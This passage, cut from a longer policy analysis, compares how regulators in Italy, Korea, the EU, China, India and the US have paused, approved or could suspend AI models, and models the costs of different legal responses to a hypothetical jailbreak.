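| Conditions | Nine, published, with deadlines | None | Specific corrections to data handling | Measures promised in X's letter | "Effective" safeguards, with no published measure |
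| Who checked | The Garante, largely from OpenAI's reports | Nobody, since there was nothing to meet | The regulator, using its own technical analysis | The ministry | The regulator |
| Afterwards | One condition unmet; a fine, later annulled | Website still reachable | Downloads resumed, with a report due | Conditional return | Return with continued monitoring |

Companies met conditions fastest when they only had to publish something or add a form. Those conditions are also the easiest to check. They are a poor guide to fixing a jailbreak, because a developer can announce a new safeguard that testers then get past. Grok is the closest comparison, because the dispute was about what the model would produce on request, but it also has the least public evidence of a working repair.

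Korea's regulator came closest to what the US aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX, which was to make its own findings instead of relying on Boeing's. The Korean regulator could do this because it could see where the app sent data. An agency checking a jailbreak fix would need to attack the model repeatedly, which takes more skill. It would also need the developer's help to examine the safeguards closely.

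All five cases also involved a foreign company, so the regulators' power depended partly on how much the company wanted to operate in their country. OpenAI blocked Italian users when the Garante ordered it to stop, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. Indonesia and Malaysia could order internet providers to block Grok, but people could get around the blocks with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. The US government has much more power over Anthropic and OpenAI than any of these governments had, but no more over DeepSeek than Italy did.

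Ireland's privacy regulator obtained longer pauses without ordering a shutdown. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta agreed in June 2024 to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical protections for the data. In August 2024 the same regulator went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both interventions held up training but left existing products running, so customers lost nothing they already had. The regulator also had more time to act than officials would have during an active attack.

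### The European Union's power to restrict or recall a model

The European Commission does not need privacy law to act against a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act in stages:

- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through an API or to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.
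- It can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer that does not comply. The maximum is never below €15 million, even where 3% of turnover would be less.

The word "request" therefore understates the Commission's power, although the Commission enforces its requests with fines and cannot shut off a service itself. A structured dialogue can produce binding commitments. Breaking one can itself lead to a fine, so such commitments would avoid the trouble Italy had with OpenAI's campaign.

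The Act also applies procedural protections from EU product-safety law. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Anthropic had no such right when Commerce suspended its models in June.

Only the Commission can enforce these rules, so a developer could not derail a case by opening an office in another member state, as OpenAI in effect did with its Irish subsidiary. But the procedure has no overall deadline, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025. The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted or recalled any model in the first four months, so it is still unclear how quickly it would act or what repairs it would accept.

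### China's filing before launch

Since August 15, 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Legally this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before launching. Laboratories can develop and test models privately without filing.

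A technical standard from February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, set numerical thresholds for the assessment. Assessors asked the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The last requirement prevented a developer from passing with a model that refused everything.

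Much of the test concerned political content, including anything that might undermine state power or "core socialist values". The test shows that a government can write a measurable condition for release and can use it for censorship. The company could assess itself using questions it had compiled, so a good score was weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

The filing rule did not keep Chinese start-ups out. Baidu and ByteDance opened services to the public at the end of August 2023, but so did young companies such as MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Baichuan, which was less than five months old. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 services. Companies that built on a model the authorities had already accepted could use a simpler local registration, which spared them much of the cost that critics expect small developers to bear.

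This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that prior approval always locks in incumbents. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in the United States, because Beijing wanted many domestic competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their models in mainland China. The list also leaves out anyone who gave up before filing.

### India's two-week permission rule

India tried something similar with far less preparation. In February 2024 a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law over Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On March 1 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry did not define "under-tested", describe a test or set itself a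 deadline for answering requests. It told companies to comply at once and report back within 15 days, though it was unclear whether an advisory could legally bind them.

Start-up founders immediately protested against the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, who was building an AI assistant for Indian farmers, said it had demoralised him. They objected, as critics of approval regimes would predict, that a new company might not survive a wait that Google could.

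On March 4 the responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. He did not define a start-up, which left unclear whether the exemption covered a company like Perplexity, already worth about half a billion dollars. A tiny company that reached its users through a large platform might still have had to wait for that platform to get permission. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

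The episode supports the incumbency objection in one respect, since newcomers saw the rule as a threat to their survival before anyone had enforced it. But it was the largest incumbent that had provoked the ministry, and the ministry exempted start-ups within three days of issuing the rule. Small companies had more political influence than a simple theory of capture would suggest, much as Stigler found with small oil refiners. No company is publicly known to have applied for permission or been refused it, so the two weeks cannot show whether the rule would have kept newcomers out. If the advisory had exempted companies below a clear size limit from the start, it would have answered much of the protest, and the government could still have found out whether the permission requirement worked on the large platforms.

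## How a power to hold releases could be designed to resist capture

India's ministry demanded permission before working out whom the rule covered. American lawmakers have had more time and now have several detailed proposals to consider, though Congress has not passed any of them.

### The federal proposals

Amodei outlined the broadest proposal in November. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that AI was speeding up the company's research enough to cross a threshold it had set for itself.

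Under Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal, government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block commercial releases, and also internal training and use, if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Lawmakers would still have to write the "well-defined administrative process" that Amodei wants for these decisions.

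Amodei proposes controlling the pace of the whole industry by having a qualified agency block models that reach a set level of capability without safety and security to match. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that this power and the power to stop training together amount to "something close to a license to train". The leading lab would reach each level first and have to work out which safeguards are adequate, and its safeguards would then probably become the standard for every lab behind it.

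Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Energy Department would test these models, using attacks at least as strong as real jailbreaks, and could demand their code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without taking part in the testing, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

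But the bill sets no passing standard, so a developer that cooperated with testing could release a model that failed every test. The bill also sets no deadline for the testing and does not define when a developer has participated enough. A lenient department could let a company launch the day after it signed up, and a hostile one could keep asking for more material.

Two other provisions affect the risk of capture. The first counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so open-weight developers would get no exemption like the one reported in the White House framework. The second includes "significant erosion" of economic competition and healthy labour markets among the harms the department must look for, which would give any profession that feared losing work to AI a reason to lobby the testers.

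In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). They followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it and to tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would also undergo continuing assessment by licensed outside bodies.

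The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. In June, Obernolte and a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, signed the letter asking Lutnick to justify his order against Anthropic. Five weeks later they proposed giving his office explicit power to do something similar, but under a much stricter test.

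| Proposal | Could the government stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Yes, over an unacceptable risk | An essay, with no bill text |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Only if the developer did not take part in testing | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; no further action recorded by June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, over an imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026; not passed |

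LegisLetter's *S. 2938* and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record those referrals. Both bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to push lawmakers towards lighter rules. A suspension power limited to catastrophes, with Republican sponsors, has a better chance of becoming law than a requirement to get a licence before training.

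### Disclosure without approval

States have made the most progress with laws that don't include a power to hold a release. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and protect employees who raise safety concerns. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

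New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing permission to deploy, and the attorney general could have sued those that judged it wrongly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban. The amended act is close to California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

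Technology companies had lobbied against the original bill, so its fate looks more like corrosive capture than a scheme to shut out rivals. But Hochul also had a legitimate reason to want New York's rules to match California's, since complying with two sets of requirements costs small developers more than complying with one.

A disclosure law creates no approval step for incumbents to control and leaves officials little to bargain with. It relies on embarrassment before an accident and lawsuits afterwards. Amodei doubts that this is enough, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting regulation "in addition to" product liability. Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further. The FRONTIER Act would instead override new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Companies could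 comply with a single national rule more cheaply, but a company that wanted to weaken it would need to persuade only one legislature.

### Who must prove what, and by when

If the developer has to prove that a model is safe, missing information counts against release. That hurts newcomers most, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval. Requiring the government to prove danger instead would remove this disadvantage, but it would also remove much of the protection against a dangerous model that nobody has examined properly.

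Lawmakers could split the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer would have to show that it had run the required tests and handed over the results, which records could confirm. To stop the launch, the government would then have to show that those results, or its own tests, revealed a serious danger. A company could not gain by hiding evidence, because it would then fail to meet its own burden. After a suspension, the developer would have to prove only that its repair worked. The weakness is that the government could not stop the launch of a model that passed every required test but still worried an experienced official who could not yet explain why.

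Suppose an agency reviews 100 models, ten of them dangerous, and misses its deadline on 20 at random. If overdue models may launch once the deadline passes, about two dangerous ones reach the public without a finished review. If overdue models stay blocked, about 18 safe ones wait because the agency is short of staff.

If models can launch when the deadline passes without a decision, officials can't punish a company by ignoring its application, and a start-up with one product doesn't face an open-ended wait. But this gives the industry a reason to keep the agency weak, because every unfinished review becomes an approval. If models are instead blocked until the review is finished, an incumbent with models already on sale would gain from a slow agency that held up its rivals. For models below the highest level of capability, allowing release at the deadline is probably less risky, particularly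 if officials can suspend them later. Where the early tests have already found something alarming, the agency could get one extension if it gives written reasons.

### A threshold that applies to everyone

According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Officials who wanted to punish a company over a trivial flaw would struggle to meet that published threshold.

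The threshold is also high enough to exclude a lot of harm. If a jailbreak led to ten break-ins at hospitals, each costing $200 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. Adding up related incidents would fix this, though officials and developers would then argue about which ones were related.

The definition in the bill's text, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence of Fable in the June dispute was that other AI models could do the same things. That comparison would not help under this wording, although a published entry in a vulnerability database might. On the severity scale Anthropic drafted, however, a jailbreak scores zero if other models have the same ability.

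The House wording has the advantage of stopping developers from defending a dangerous model by citing equally dangerous ones from their competitors. But if five labs sold equally dangerous models, officials could lawfully suspend any one of them and leave the rest alone, so the wording also needs a rule on equal treatment.

Such a rule could require the agency to test a reported jailbreak on every comparable model within, say, a week, and either treat the models alike or publish its reasons for not doing so. In June this would have forced Commerce to explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The rule would also make holds more disruptive, because suspending three leading models at once leaves customers with no equally good alternative and takes the best tools from people defending hospitals and banks. Some officials would be unwilling to do that and would suspend none of them.

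Any statute would also have to be the only route to a safety hold. If Commerce could still send a private export-control letter, an official with a weak case would choose the letter.

### Evaluators, and who pays them

Independent evaluators reduce officials' dependence on what the labs tell them, but only if the evaluators do not depend on the labs either. Cybersecurity Dive reported that under the June draft, the testing body CAISI would certify evaluators and each large developer would have to "retain" one. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for creating a "competitive marketplace" of evaluators. Competition should make evaluators cheaper and more inventive, but if the developers are the customers, it will also reward evaluators whose reports cause developers the least trouble.

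Letting developers choose which evaluator's report to publish could let many more dangerous flaws through. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous flaw, independently of the others. With one evaluator assigned at random, the flaw gets through 20% of the time. If the developer can quietly consult three and publish the most favourable report, it gets through 49% of the time. Random assignment, which Anthropic suggested in June for high-stakes cases, removes that choice. A cheaper safeguard would be to make developers disclose every evaluator they hired and every report they received.

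Evaluators assigned at random may know less about the model and need time to learn it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would know it better. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the bank examiners who work on site. An evaluator who has spent a year inside a lab will notice changes that a visitor would miss, but will also have friends there and may hope for a job. Rotating evaluators between labs and barring them from joining one for a year or two afterwards would reduce these conflicts of interest, but it would also shrink the already small pool of people willing to do the work.

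The government could collect a levy from developers and pay the evaluators itself. Suppose two developers, one with $20 billion in revenue and one with $501 million, each need the $10 million review from the earlier example. If they shared the $20 million total in proportion to revenue, the larger would pay about $19.5 million and the smaller about $490,000. This would remove most of the cost that critics say would shut out newcomers. It would not reduce delays, and an agency funded largely by two or three companies might hesitate to damage them.

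### Size thresholds

The FRONTIER Act's duties rise with a developer's size, so a growing firm faces a smaller jump in costs than it would if all the duties began at a single threshold. Franklin says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

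Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether a $500 million revenue exemption frees them from higher compliance costs. They may be right, since a large customer or cloud provider could demand the same paperwork from an exempt supplier. A regulator could check by asking exempt firms each year how much they spent on compliance.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses only computing power to decide which developers are covered, so it would cover a start-up with no revenue that trained a large enough model. This threshold would be hard to abuse but slow to adapt as small models improved, because the energy secretary could change the definition only with a joint resolution of Congress. It seems better to exempt small firms from fees and routine reports but keep them subject to emergency suspension, since the power to suspend doesn't burden them unless officials use it.

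### Appeal and expiry

A quick appeal is the main protection against an official acting out of spite, and the June order showed why it has to be quick. A judge or an independent panel could rule within five working days while the model stays off. If the suspension had to wait for the appeal, a developer could keep a dangerous model running just by appealing. Judges would need technical help, and some of the evidence would be secret, so a specialist panel with security clearances might do better than a general court. Anyone who wanted to influence the panel would also have fewer people to target.

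If only developers can appeal, the agency's officials would lose cases for being too strict but never for being too lenient, and over the years they would learn to approve releases. One remedy is to let an evaluator who found a serious danger demand a written answer when the agency declines to act. Letting competitors appeal would be a mistake, because they would use appeals to slow each other down.

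The power itself could expire. The Senate bill's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360 days the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system based on the test results. With an expiry date, companies that benefit from the regime couldn't keep it by default. But their lobbyists would know the date in advance, and if Congress was deadlocked that year, the power would lapse no matter how dangerous the models had become.

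Seven years is also a long time in this field. OpenAI would release about 45 major models before the first review if it kept up its pace from the summer of 2026. Two or three years would suit an untested power better. Congress could reduce the risk from a lapse by letting existing suspensions continue until a court had reviewed them.

### One jailbreak under three laws

Three days after a model's launch, a researcher reports a jailbreak that unblocks one behaviour, writing attack code for one kind of software. Nobody knows yet whether it also unblocks anything worse.

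This example uses the same assumed figures for Fable as before. If the trick yields only what the researcher saw, leaving the model on sale causes $100,000 of extra harm a day. If it gives access to the model's full hacking ability, the extra harm is $50 million a day. Switching the model off costs its users $4 million a day. Independent testers need three days to find out which case it is, and the developer needs 14 days to produce a working repair.

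Under an approval statute, the regulator has already cleared the model. It may have caught other jailbreaks in its review before launch, which is the main benefit of approval, but it missed this one. The repair changes the safeguards the regulator approved. If changed safeguards need a fresh 30-day review, a repair that is ready on day 17 reaches users on day 47. Until then, the regulator can either withdraw approval, which leaves users without the model, or keep it in place while attackers can still use the jailbreak.

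If officials have the power to suspend a model, they switch it off on day three while testers try the technique on harder tasks. If the testers find nothing more, the model returns on day six and the developer finishes the repair with it running. If they find something serious, the model stays off until day 17.

Under a law like California's, the developer decides whether to hold the release. The jailbreak has hurt nobody, so it probably isn't a critical safety incident that the company has to report to the state. Even if it were, the repair would be finished before the ordinary 15-day reporting deadline.

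| Law | What happens to the model | Loss if the jailbreak is minor | Loss if it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, withdrawn after the report | Off for 44 days | $176 million | $176 million |
| Approval, left in place | On, unrepaired for 44 days | $4.4 million | $2.2 billion |
| Power to suspend | Off for 3 days if minor, 14 if serious | $13.1 million | $56 million |
| Disclosure only, developer keeps selling | On, unrepaired for 14 days | $1.4 million | $700 million |

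Approval does worst here because it requires safety repairs to be checked before developers install them, a rule that could be avoided. A sensible approval statute would let developers install repairs at once and have them checked afterwards. It would also need its own suspension power for cases like this. The disclosure law does best if the jailbreak is minor, as most probably are. It would also do much better in the serious case if the developer tested the technique quickly and voluntarily withdrew the model, as a careful company might.

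On these numbers, the power to suspend beats disclosure if the chance of a serious jailbreak is above about 1.8%. That is lower than the 8% needed to justify an open-ended hold in the earlier example, because this hold ends as soon as testers finish without finding a serious jailbreak. The FRONTIER Act might not allow this hold, because on day three officials could not show an imminent catastrophic risk. The purpose of the hold is to find out whether there is one. Lawmakers could set a low standard for a single three-day testing hold, keep the catastrophic-risk standard for anything longer, and bar officials from repeating the short hold for the same technique.

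The result depends heavily on officials keeping to the timetable. If they kept the model off for 18 days, the length of the June controls, whatever the testers found, the loss would always be $72 million. The power would then do more good than harm only if the chance of a serious jailbreak exceeded about 10%.
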